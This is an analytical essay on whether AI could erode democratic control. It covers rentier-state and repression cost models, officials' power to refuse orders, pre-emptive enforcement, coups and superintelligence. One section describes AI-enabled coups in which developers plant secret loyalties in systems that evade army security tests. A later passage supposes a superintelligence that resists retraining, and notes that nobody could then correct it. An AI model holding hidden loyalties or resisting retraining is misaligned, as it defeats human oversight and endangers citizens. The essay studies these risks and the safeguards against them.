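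In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a more economic version of the argument. They name it after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their power. AI that does every job better and more cheaply would remove the first reason, while better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would weaken the second.

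Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and they still need people to get it out of the ground. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they say the curse will have taken hold when the revenue of states with advanced AI looks more like that of oil producers. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022 the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes, so by this measure rich democracies were still a long way from the curse.

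In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats the danger as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be catastrophic. He argues that the rich have always depended on other people's work. Even a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith, and was bound to them by custom. Advanced AI and robots could end this dependence. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, spends the profits on food and servants, and pays tax at almost every step. If the factory made robots instead, and the robots grew the family's food and kept its house, the family would have no transactions left to tax.

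The three accounts disagree about who would end up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think even politicians may lose their influence to systems that nobody fully directs. Drago and Laine expect human-run states and companies to keep the power, at least for a while. Carvalho describes a small elite that retreats into "palace households" and a state that may be too poor to control much, although he also expects rulers to use AI surveillance against dissent. All three accounts predict that ordinary people will lose influence, but only the first two clearly predict a strong state.

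### Taxes, war and the fear of revolt

These arguments rest on an older theory of why governments share power. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers needed money and men for their wars and had to bargain with the people who could supply them, and that over time this bargaining produced representative institutions. War did not have this effect everywhere. The sociologist Miguel Centeno found that Latin American states mostly paid for their wars without raising domestic taxes, by borrowing abroad or selling a commodity, as Peru did with guano. This suggests that the bargaining came from the need for taxes rather than from war itself.

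The theory of the rentier state, which Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed in the 1980s, applies the same reasoning to oil. A government with a large oil income has less need to tax its people, so they have less reason to demand a say and less to bargain with. The government can also use the money to keep the army and the leading families loyal.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution. In their account, promising money alone would not have been enough, because a government could break that promise once the unrest ended. The vote made the concession harder to take back. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, is believed to have said that the purpose of the reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

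In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) reviews research on the rise of democracy and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007, yet the rebels of 2011 needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Von Knebel gives more weight to states' need for large armies, war taxes and educated workers, and notes that most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars.

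Gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat that Acemoglu and Robinson had in mind, since a general strike can frighten a government without any violence. Whichever explanation is right, AI could weaken citizens' influence, because it could reduce the state's need for conscripts and skilled workers as well as its fear of revolt. If von Knebel is right, citizens could lose influence even while a revolt still had a good chance of success.

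### When a ruler concedes

A small model, much simpler than the ones economists use, helps to separate these causes. Suppose citizens demand free elections. The ruler can repress them, which costs R in police and equipment and L in lost output when people strike, emigrate or work badly. Or the ruler can concede, at a cost of C in lost power and income. A ruler who cares only about these costs represses when

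R + L < C

In a country that runs on human labour, the figures might be, to invent an example, R = 30, L = 50 and C = 40. Repression then costs R + L = 80 and concession costs C = 40, so the ruler concedes. If AI makes surveillance cheap and does most of the country's work, R might fall to 10 and L to 5. Repression then costs 15 while concession still costs 40, so the ruler represses. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, describes the fall in L: a strike has little force if the country produces almost as much without the strikers.

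With these figures, cheap surveillance alone would not lead the ruler to repress. If R fell to 10 but L stayed at 50, repression would cost 60 and the ruler would still concede. If L fell to 5 and R stayed at 30, repression would cost 35 and the ruler would repress. Other figures could give a different result, but this example shows why the loss of economic need should be considered separately from surveillance.

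Rulers may also care about their citizens. Let W be the weight that the ruler gives to citizens' welfare, in the same units, so that harming them adds W to the cost of repression. The ruler now represses when

R + L + W < C

After automation R + L is 15, so the ruler concedes only if W is greater than 25, whereas before automation the ruler would have conceded even if W were zero. A callous ruler and a kind one used to make the same choice because both needed their citizens, but with automation they choose differently. AI gives every ruler an incentive to repress, but it also makes the result depend more on the ruler's character.

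This is a serious problem for the claim that control will grow whoever governs, but it is only partly reassuring. A ruler with a W of 30 will concede, but could be succeeded by one with a W of 20, who will not. A government that represses its opponents can stop them from replacing it.

The cost of conceding may change as well. If AI makes a country much richer, the ruler could give everyone a comfortable income at little cost. If C fell to 12, even a ruler who cared nothing for citizens would concede rather than spend 15 on repression. But the ruler might have more to lose from free elections, because whoever won them would control all the AI revenue. A selfish ruler might therefore give people money and refuse them the vote.

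The model leaves out another option, which is to do nothing. If the ruler would lose only 8 from the people's anger, the ruler loses least by ignoring them. A ruler may therefore neglect people who can do no damage rather than control them.

### What oil-rich states show

Oil-rich dictatorships have produced both of these results. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014 both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

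Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. This fits the model, because rulers with oil income spent generously on their citizens if they feared revolt and neglected them if they did not. The welfare states did not give citizens power, and Oman's sultan remained an absolute ruler. Some writers on AI overlook these differences between oil states. Irwin and colleagues say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

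Drago and Laine do not expect the Omani route to be available to autocracies with advanced AI. A ruler who gave way under threat could later return to repression, and AI may let governments detect threats before they become serious.

Political scientists have argued for years about a separate question, whether oil makes countries less democratic. Many earlier studies compared countries that had oil with countries that didn't, but these differ in many other ways. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They found that reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run and, if anything, did the opposite.

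Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross reanalysed the same data in 2014. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. They argue that foreign companies took much of the oil money until governments in developing countries gained control of it in the 1970s, and that from then on oil hindered moves towards democracy.

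If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm comes from money that reaches a government without passing through its citizens' hands, and a country can have plenty of oil without its government receiving such money. The parallel with AI would then be closest in the few countries that host the leading AI companies and can tax or own them. A country that buys its AI from abroad would be more like an oil producer of the 1950s. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), which models how much AI profit the public can claim, similarly distinguishes hosts from importers. It also warns that countries competing to attract AI firms may keep that claim small.

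In one scenario in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreigners start with 60% of the shares in a country's companies. The state taxes income at 30%, becomes the main domestic saver and buys most of the new shares, so the foreign stake shrinks over time. In the meantime, profits leaving the country reduce what the government can tax. Such a government might need its citizens less than before and still be short of money.

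Oil and AI differ in another way that could favour democracy. Von Knebel reports an argument by the political scientist Carles Boix that elites resist democracy less when they can move their capital abroad, because voters then can't tax it heavily. An oil field can't be moved, but AI profits probably can. Owners of AI companies may therefore have less to fear from elections than a king with an oil field, but for the same reason voters would have less tax revenue to distribute.

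Norway is the usual example of a country that grew rich from oil and remained a healthy democracy. Its sovereign wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, also cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden makes the same point about Norway, which had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service since 1905, long before it found oil.

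One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected to its comparison of Norway with Congo, because the two differ in too many ways to prove that institutions made the difference. Masi and Ricciuti partly answer this objection with a wider comparison. A bigger problem is that Norway never stopped needing its citizens. If oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, much of the other 70% comes from people's work and spending. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall, but we can learn little from it about a state whose citizens contribute almost nothing.

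### Taxes and ownership

A common reply is that governments can tax AI and share the proceeds. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which is a surcharge on the use of AI models. Companies charge for this use by the token, a small piece of text. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government ten cents. Each government would collect the tax where people use the model rather than where the company runs it, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

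Such a tax could keep people out of poverty, but it would do less to preserve their influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when people live on state payments, economic leverage shifts from them to the government. The government could threaten to stop the payments, as benefits offices already do. A state funded by AI taxes that paid its citizens an allowance would be a full rentier state, however generous the allowance.

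Irwin and colleagues would apply the token tax only to final consumers, which might help because the government's revenue would then depend on people having money to spend. But if most of that money came from government payments, the government would only be getting part of its own money back. Carvalho worries that taxes on consumption will raise little if mass unemployment leaves people with little to spend.

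Broad ownership goes further because it could give citizens something to withhold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a value-added tax on AI services with rebates for the public. It also looks for a way to give people the kind of leverage workers have because they can refuse to work. Drago and Laine want AI systems that answer to individual users and give everyone some control in the economy.

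In the model, ownership of this kind would raise L. With R at 10 and C at 40, a ruler indifferent to citizens will concede only if repression puts more than 30 of output at risk. Shares in a national fund would not create that risk if the government managed the fund and the data centres kept running whatever the shareholders thought. Citizens would need the power to switch off or withdraw a large part of the country's AI, and that power would have to be hard for the government to take away. Even Norway's fund does not give citizens this power, since the state runs it.

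### Votes and counter-mobilisation

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and could use it to redistribute the gains, above all to those who lost their jobs. The political influence of pensioners offers some support for this view. Most of them no longer work, but politicians court them because they vote. However, workers pay for those pensions and expect to draw their own one day, and no democracy has yet had nearly all its citizens out of work.

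Votes can also lose influence even if everyone keeps the right to vote. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority approval and can pay to change public opinion. In the model, a single elite has a reason to keep society divided. To win a majority for a policy, it has to change the minds of 31 in every 100 people if 80% oppose the policy, but only two if 51% do. An evenly split public therefore costs little to sway whenever the elite's needs change, and the elite moves towards such a split faster as AI lowers the cost of persuasion.

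Competition between two elites can reverse this result, because either may prefer a more united public that its rival will find hard to win over. The model assumes that elites still need a majority and therefore spend money on persuading people, so it doesn't predict that votes will stop mattering. A ruler who could safely cancel elections wouldn't need to spend that money.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more basic objection that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict and organised opposition. People would interpret what was happening to them and respond, perhaps well before AI had done what they feared. The industrial revolution is a precedent, since, according to Carvalho, the threat of socialist revolution led the advanced economies to build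 welfare states.

Kulveit and colleagues address opposition by arguing that companies that profit from replacing people will spend part of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, making resistance harder as it becomes more urgent. This is a reason to expect a struggle, but it doesn't show who would win. Citizens are in the strongest position early on, while L is still high and a strike is expensive. Irwin and colleagues therefore want governments to pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

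Citizens would then have to keep the rights they won in that period without the leverage they used to win them. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument gives some reason for hope, because people demanded the vote so that they would not have to threaten revolt every year. But a vote binds a ruler only if courts, officials and soldiers enforce the result, and a government may have automated much of their work too.

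## The view that control grows when no human official can refuse

A ruler who no longer depends on citizens' work still needs somebody to carry out orders, and that person may refuse. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox that evening. The refusals showed the public that two senior lawyers thought the order was wrong, and after an outcry the administration appointed a new prosecutor within two weeks. If software had handled dismissals, there would have been no resignations to alert the public.

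In an essay in The Regulatory Review, Michael Livermore makes the more general argument that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials argue with each other, talk back to their superiors and delay decisions they oppose. Social scientists often treat such behaviour as a fault, part of the "principal-agent problem" of getting agents to do what a principal, such as a minister, wants. Livermore thinks a liberal state needs agents who sometimes don't comply, even when the principal is an elected legislature, because objections and delays can stop hasty or tyrannical decisions. The American founders divided power so that institutions would obstruct one another, and they assumed that people would staff those institutions.

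Livermore accepts that engineers can reduce bias and errors in government software, but his worry applies even to a system without these faults. Suppose a program decides disability claims faster and more consistently than caseworkers do. The government then has a good reason to use it for more claims and keep fewer caseworkers, and that reason gets stronger as the program improves. This leaves fewer people who could respond to something in a claimant's life that the form doesn't cover.

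Livermore would not accept sign-off by isolated workers clicking "approve", because they have no colleagues to argue with and no forum to object in. Richardson could refuse effectively because he had a public office to resign from and knew what the order was for.

### Twenty officials or twenty copies

An invented example shows how much refusal could matter. Suppose a government wants to punish donors to the opposition with tax penalties. The order needs 20 officials, who compile the list, open the files, sign the notices and so on, and any one of them can stop it. If each complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that the order goes through is

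0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Now suppose 20 copies of one AI model do these jobs, and they either all comply or all refuse. If the model complies 90% of the time, the order is carried out 90% of the time.

An order gets two refusals on average, whether it goes to the officials or to the AI copies. But the officials' refusals are spread over many orders, so most orders are refused by at least one official. The copies all refuse the same one order in ten and carry out the other nine.

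AI systems may behave alike. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that developers will probably build most legal AI agents on a handful of base models. An agent that drafts a law and another that judges cases under it could then share values and quirks. Kolt is writing about future systems that outperform people, but today's governments could also buy one model for many jobs. Using several models would help. If five models did four jobs each and refused independently, the order would go through 59% of the time.

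The example may overstate how often human officials would block an order, because it assumes that the government can't replace anyone who refuses. Nixon needed only one of three men to comply. If the government could replace each of the 20 officials once, with somebody equally likely to comply, the chance of filling each post with a willing person would rise to 99%, and the order would go through about 82% of the time.

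It also assumes that officials decide independently, though they talk to each other and fear the same superiors. Suppose that half the time fear makes all of them comply, and the rest of the time each complies with probability 0.8. Average compliance is still 0.9, but the order now succeeds about 51% of the time.

| Who carries out the order | Chance that it goes through |
|---|---|
| 20 independent officials | 12% |
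| 20 officials who are all frightened half the time | 51% |
| Five independent models with four jobs each | 59% |
| 20 independent officials, each replaceable once | 82% |
| 20 copies of one model | 90% |

The biggest assumption is that one refusal is enough to stop an order. Some orders need only a certain number of willing people, as when police break up a demonstration. If 11 of the 20 were enough, independent officials would carry out the order more than 99.99% of the time, and identical copies 90% of the time. The copies would then be the better safeguard, because they would all refuse together.

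Copies of the model might also act differently from one another. One that sees the donors' names and the minister's message might refuse, while another that is given only a spreadsheet to sort would have no information about what the task is for. The 0.9 figure for the model is arbitrary, too. Livermore writes that an algorithm "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders", but a developer could train a model to refuse unlawful ones, which would lower the figure for all 20 jobs at once.

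### Rulers who only sign

Livermore expects power to flow to the few people at the top when officials disappear. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, thinks these few may lose power too. Niu uses Chinese history to show how a ruler can keep the formal right to decide but lose the practical capacity to govern.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he could hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was still far too much for one man, so secretaries began to attach a slip with a proposed reply to each document, which the emperor could approve or rewrite in red ink. Approving a reply was much quicker than rewriting it, which meant working through the whole matter again. Niu quotes the dynasty's official history: "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

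Under the earlier Tang dynasty, emperors had used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military papers past a slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually began to decide which reports the emperor saw first, which let them influence his decisions without forging anything. If news of a famine arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign, it could not affect his decision.

A modern official may rely on a search tool to pick the documents and a language model to summarise them and draft a decision. To check the draft properly, the official would have to read the original files, repeating the work the software was meant to save. An official who wrongly overrides the system will also take the blame, while one who approves a bad draft can blame the software. Officials may therefore stop refusing even when the rules let them refuse.

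Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Efficient governments may deal with failures internally, out of public view, or capable governments may make fewer mistakes. Niu presents the comparison only as a test of whether the idea is plausible.

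The Ming example partly supports the claim that a ruler's character makes no difference. A lenient minister who signs 300 drafts a day may run a harsh benefits office without knowing it. However, a person or company still chooses what the search tool looks for and how the drafts treat doubtful cases, so their aims matter.

### Rules that nobody can break

Software can also take away citizens' chances to refuse. Most laws leave people able to disobey and risk punishment. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, contrasts this with "pre-emptive governance", in which whoever runs a system designs it to make the forbidden act impossible. For instance, to stop users of its virtual world from groping each other's avatars, Meta put a boundary around each avatar that others could not cross.

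Few people would complain about that boundary, but a government could enforce almost any rule this way. Suppose a government ran the country's payment system and programmed it to reject donations to a banned protest group. People who tried to donate would commit no offence, so the government would not have to arrest or try anyone, and supporters would have no trial to gather outside.

Lazar takes the idea to its limit with an imaginary place called Pre-Emptopolis, whose inhabitants spend most of their lives inside one set of online systems. The systems prevent them from stealing, hitting anyone or sending messages that break the designers' rules, so obeying the law is not a choice.

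In his view, ordinary law has two "accidental virtues", meaning unintended benefits of a practical limitation. He compares them to the fairness of insurance, in which lucky people help to pay for unlucky ones because nobody knows in advance who will be lucky. Better predictions could end that arrangement. Similarly, a government that relies on people to follow its laws has to tell them what the laws are, whereas a pre-emptive system works just as well if nobody knows the rules. People who know a law can criticise it, or break it openly and invite others to join them.

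Lazar adds that people who could disobey but choose not to show at least minimal support for the government. In Pre-Emptopolis, everyone would comply whether or not they supported their rulers, so the rulers could not infer support from compliance.

No software is perfectly secure, and skilled people might find ways around it. Lazar replies that this would help them privately but wouldn't give anyone else a protest to join. He also writes that "affordances are not guarantees", meaning that the technology makes authoritarian rule easier, and so more likely unless people deliberately preserve ways to resist. Most of his examples are online platforms, where designers control everything a user can do. A state can't remove the option of standing in a square in the same way, although it could stop the trains that bring people there.

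Physical barriers can be pre-emptive too, but people have usually operated them. On 9 November 1989, an East German official announced, too early and in confusing terms, that citizens could travel abroad. Crowds gathered at the Bornholmer Straße crossing in the Berlin Wall. Harald Jäger, an officer in charge there, repeatedly telephoned his superiors, got no usable order, and finally opened the gate. An automatic gate would have stayed shut until someone with access changed its settings.

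### Why some legal scholars want room to break the law

Perfect enforcement means that a government detects and punishes every breach of a rule, or makes breaches physically impossible. In *The right to break the law?*, the Dutch legal scholar Bart Custers (2023) calls the first method surveillance and the second technoregulation. For example, using cameras to fine every speeding driver is surveillance, while fitting cars with a device that stops them from going too fast is technoregulation.

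Custers thinks both could stop the law from developing. The Netherlands recorded about 7.8 million traffic offences in 2020. When police and prosecutors have too few people to pursue every offence, they have to concentrate on the ones that matter. Software removes that limit, and officials find it hard to ignore an offence once a system has reported it.

Technoregulation can also leave courts with nothing to decide. Custers gives the example of a driver who gets a speeding fine while taking his wife to hospital because her waters have broken. He can explain this to a judge, who can cancel the fine. If his car had prevented him from speeding, there would have been no fine to contest. Courts refine the law through disputed cases, so with fewer cases they have fewer chances to correct a rule that works badly.

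He compares the process to evolution. Most mutations don't help, but a species without genetic variation can't adapt when its surroundings change. Similarly, most lawbreaking is bad, but some of it shows that a rule has become unfair. In the 1970s and 1980s, many Western countries stopped prosecuting blasphemy, and many of them later repealed the laws against it. The comparison is imperfect because legislators can create variation deliberately, for example by trying a new rule in one city or giving a law an expiry date. But they are unlikely to do this for groups they ignore.

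Kolt is concerned that if AI agents punished every offence immediately, people who wanted to challenge a law might face penalties before a court could hear their case. The agents could also police the online conversations in which people organise civil disobedience.

The legal philosopher Klaus Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, considers laws that software tailors to each person. In an example he takes from Casey and Niblett, a "micro-directive" sets a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. Günther fears that such laws would destroy solidarity, because citizens who didn't know what the state required of others could not imagine themselves in those people's position. He also expects people to get worse at moral judgement if they no longer have to decide whether to follow a rule. This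 is plausible, but he supports it with philosophical argument rather than evidence about people who live under such systems.

The title of Custers's article is misleading, since he denies that citizens have a right to break the law. If people could choose which laws applied to them, he says, there would be no point in having laws. He would rather let police officers and judges decide when not to enforce a rule, as long as they explain their reasons. Günther similarly accepts that it would be hard to object to a car that won't start for a drunk driver, and treats the use of such technology as a question of degree. Both want to keep perfect enforcement away from rules that people may one day have good reason to challenge. But a government may not know which rules those are, or may not want to find out.

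### What lawbreaking did in Montgomery

Custers cites racial segregation in the United States as a case where the legal procedures for changing unjust laws were themselves unjust. Events on the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, are a good test of how much reform depended on breaking the law. In March 1955 police arrested Claudette Colvin, a 15-year-old Black schoolgirl, for refusing to give up her seat to a white passenger. In December they arrested Rosa Parks for the same reason, and a court fined her $10 plus costs. Black residents then boycotted the buses for more than a year.

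Parks's own appeal made little progress in the state courts. Lawyers brought a separate federal case on behalf of Colvin and three other women, and in November 1956 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that segregation on the buses was unconstitutional.

Lawbreaking was therefore only part of what changed the law. A boycott put economic pressure on the bus company, and a lawsuit produced the ruling. The suit might have succeeded without any arrests, but the arrests gave the campaign publicity and people willing to sue. The usual alternative of persuading legislators was closed, because officials kept most Black Alabamians off the electoral roll and legislators had little reason to listen to them.

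Better surveillance would hardly have hindered Rosa Parks. She refused in front of the driver, who called the police, and her arrest brought people together. But a bus that used electronic tickets to lock Black passengers out of the front section could have prevented her refusal, because she would have had no seat to give up. The boycott and the lawsuit would still have been possible, though perhaps with less to set them off.

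Detection alone is enough to stop people who break the law in secret. People could not have hidden fugitive slaves for long before the American Civil War if the authorities had known where everybody was. The case for imperfect detection therefore rests mostly on secret lawbreaking. Civil disobedience, which is public by definition, requires that people still be able to break the rule.

### What discretion has also protected

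The officials who ran segregation had wide discretion too. Voter registration officers in the South could choose difficult questions for Black applicants and decide whether the answers were good enough. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, state and local officials obstructed the change for years, arguing with their superiors and stalling, just as Livermore's officials do. Such resistance slows down whatever a government is trying to do, including protecting a minority.

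An earlier example comes from the 1880s, when San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building. Its supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and allowed some 80 non-Chinese applicants to stay in business, until the Supreme Court ruled against the city in 1886. A simple program that applied the same safety test to every building would have been fairer. Livermore himself admits that consistency is extremely important in criminal sentencing, where the choice of judge or prosecutor can determine whether someone gets years in prison or supervised release.

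Discretion gives corrupt officials something to sell, as in the Albanian tenders, and it can block proper orders even when nobody is malicious. Suppose each of the 20 officials in the earlier example blocks a proper order one time in a hundred, through error, laziness or the hope of a bribe. About 18% of proper orders would then fail. Whether friction is worth having depends on how much more often officials block bad orders than good ones, and Livermore gives no figures for this.

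Selective prosecution could get worse if governments automated the detection of offences but left prosecution to human discretion. When nearly everyone has broken some tax or traffic rule, an official who chooses whom to charge can choose a political opponent. Today that official has to find an offence first, but a system that detected every offence would supply one for almost anybody. Custers's rule that officials must explain why they depart from the law would help a little, because auditors could check the records for bias, but the auditors would have to be independent of the government that was choosing the targets.

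People have also often obeyed terrible orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, and offered to excuse those who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at first. Others dropped out during the shooting, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day because it did not need every man to take part.

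At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. He saved several people, but other soldiers had already killed hundreds.

Rulers can also set out to destroy the habit of objecting. Niu retells the story of Zhao Gao, a chancellor at the Qin court in the third century BC, who presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some kept quiet and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the last group prosecuted. The court still had human officials, but the rest were too frightened to oppose him.

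A different reply to the scholars is that strict enforcement may get bad laws repealed faster. US President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no more effective way to get them repealed. A bad law can survive for decades if the police apply it only to people with no influence, but legislators would soon hear about it if their friends and donors were being fined. When Iowa's Senate voted in 2018 to ban traffic cameras, some supporters argued, according to Custers, that drivers should have a sporting chance of getting away with breaking the law. This was a reaction against strict enforcement, but it targeted the cameras and left the speed limits alone.

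Grant's method works best when a law burdens people whom legislators care about. White Alabamians could have easily tolerated perfect enforcement of segregation on the buses, because the law hardly burdened them. Micro-directives could weaken the method even for speed limits, since drivers who each had a personal limit would not know whether others shared their complaint.

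## The view that the outcome depends on who governs and how the systems are built

In all the arguments that control will grow, people still make some decisions. An agency decides how heavily to penalise a fraud system for influencing claimants, and a developer decides whether a model will refuse an unlawful order. According to a fourth view, such decisions determine the outcome, and AI has no political direction of its own. Somebody has to decide whether a program that reads every contract the state signs looks for ministers who take bribes or for firms that fund the opposition.

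Divided Germany offers some historical support for this view. From 1949 to 1990 two governments ruled people who shared a language and most of their history. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, employed about 91,000 people full time in a country of 16 million, and ran even more informers. West Germany had many more telephones and computers but nothing comparable to the Stasi, so equipment can't explain the difference.

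The comparison shows that telephones and filing systems could serve a free state or a police state, but AI might be different. Critics can reply that the Stasi needed those 91,000 people, and that a technology that does the same work without them may be harder to restrain.

### Coups with loyal machines

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the danger depends on who controls the systems. If AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, military planning and hacking, a small group, or even one person, could use it to seize power, including in an established democracy.

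A head of state might seize power by replacing soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty to him that the army's security tests would miss, so that they could later act on his behalf. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, write propaganda or design weapons without human engineers who could warn the public.

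Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since a government that puts them in its army will face pressure to make them follow the law. It worries that leaders will push for loyalty instead. In one scenario, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict. Some of the robots' decisions then favour the head of state even when his orders are illegal.

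The proposed safeguards include audits for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several independent suppliers, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A government would need more than one of these, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of delivering systems with a secret loyalty. If one supplier equips the whole army, the whole army has a 5% chance of being compromised. If five suppliers equip a fifth each, and their risks are independent, the chance that most of the army is compromised falls to about 0.1%, but the chance that at least a fifth of it is compromised rises to about 23%.

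The figure that matters depends on how much force a coup needs. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Splitting the contracts is therefore a good defence only if the rest of the army can respond in time.

### Between a despotic state and an absent one

AI could also leave a state with too little power. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives this risk as much attention as tyranny. It borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from a 2019 book by Acemoglu and Robinson. A free society needs a state strong enough to keep order and enforce rights, and citizens strong enough to restrain it. A state that becomes too powerful is a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan".

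Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people across all kinds of decisions. Bullock and colleagues think it could push a society out of the corridor on either side. AGI could give a government unprecedented surveillance, or spread so fast among companies, criminals and other groups that the government lost its authority. They look for these effects in officials' individual decisions, in the structure of agencies as software links them together, and in how citizens' views reach the people in power.

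The risk of collapse complicates the advice to keep AI out of government. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that a government that adopts AI too slowly will let bad actors "run circles around" it, while one that adopts it too fast may enable surveillance. A weak government could even lead to despotism, if a public tired of AI-assisted fraud accepted emergency powers it would otherwise have rejected.

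Bullock and colleagues mention a government fraud-detection system that shows how much can depend on the institution using the software. The system identified fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. But the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

They recommend privacy-enhancing technology, agencies that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and new ways for citizens to take part in government. But their framework gives no way to measure how wide the corridor is, or how far a given system would move a society within it. They also describe liberal institutions as an equilibrium that depends on technology and may not survive. If AI strengthens the state much more easily than it strengthens citizens, institutions will still decide the outcome, but a free society will be harder to secure.

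### If one group controlled a superintelligence

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is the hardest case for this view. Some people argue that it would end liberal democracy whoever built it, because democracy depends on nobody being able to overpower everyone else. For example, the head of a government research agency that controlled a superintelligence might decide to take power. If the president sent the army to seize the data centre, the system could defeat it, and if the legislature ordered the agency to hand the system over, the agency could ignore the order. This would be true whether the country had previously been a democracy or a dictatorship.

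The people who make this argument also grant that liberal democracy might survive, but only if whoever controlled the system allowed it to. If every possible holder could defeat all opposition, the capacity reading of holder-independence is true for superintelligence. But the use reading is false if some holders would let citizens keep their freedoms, because the use of that capacity would then depend on the holder's character.

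If whoever held power were benevolent, people could go on voting, publishing and suing the government. Whether democracy would still have ended depends on what freedom requires. By Pettit's standard, people would be unfree because they could do these things only as long as the ruler was willing to let them.

Under this argument, people could avoid this outcome in two ways, both of which depend on how they build and distribute the systems. The first is slow progress, with AI spread so widely at each stage that no new model could overpower all the copies of the last one. This is difficult when the best models need enormous data centres. The second is a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses any order to abolish it. Such a system would also have to resist retraining, or its owner could remove the protection. But then nobody could correct it if its designers had misunderstood what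 democracy requires.

The argument also depends on the assumption that one group gets far ahead of everyone else. If several rivals had systems of similar strength, each would limit what the others could do, and the capacity reading would be much weaker.

### Giving citizens AI of their own

Optimists want to use AI to strengthen citizens' power relative to the state. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving each citizen an AI delegate trained on that person's political views and moral intuitions. The delegates would read every bill and vote on it, and citizens could decide for themselves whenever they wanted. This would make direct democracy practical even though no human voter has time to study all the legislation a modern state produces.

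The scheme would require a detailed record of every citizen's politics, which a repressive government would want. Lavi answers that banks and armies manage to protect their secrets, that people care less about political privacy than they used to, and that they may no longer need it once power is widely shared. The last reply applies only once the scheme has succeeded. While the scheme was being introduced, the old government would still be in office and might be able to read the files.

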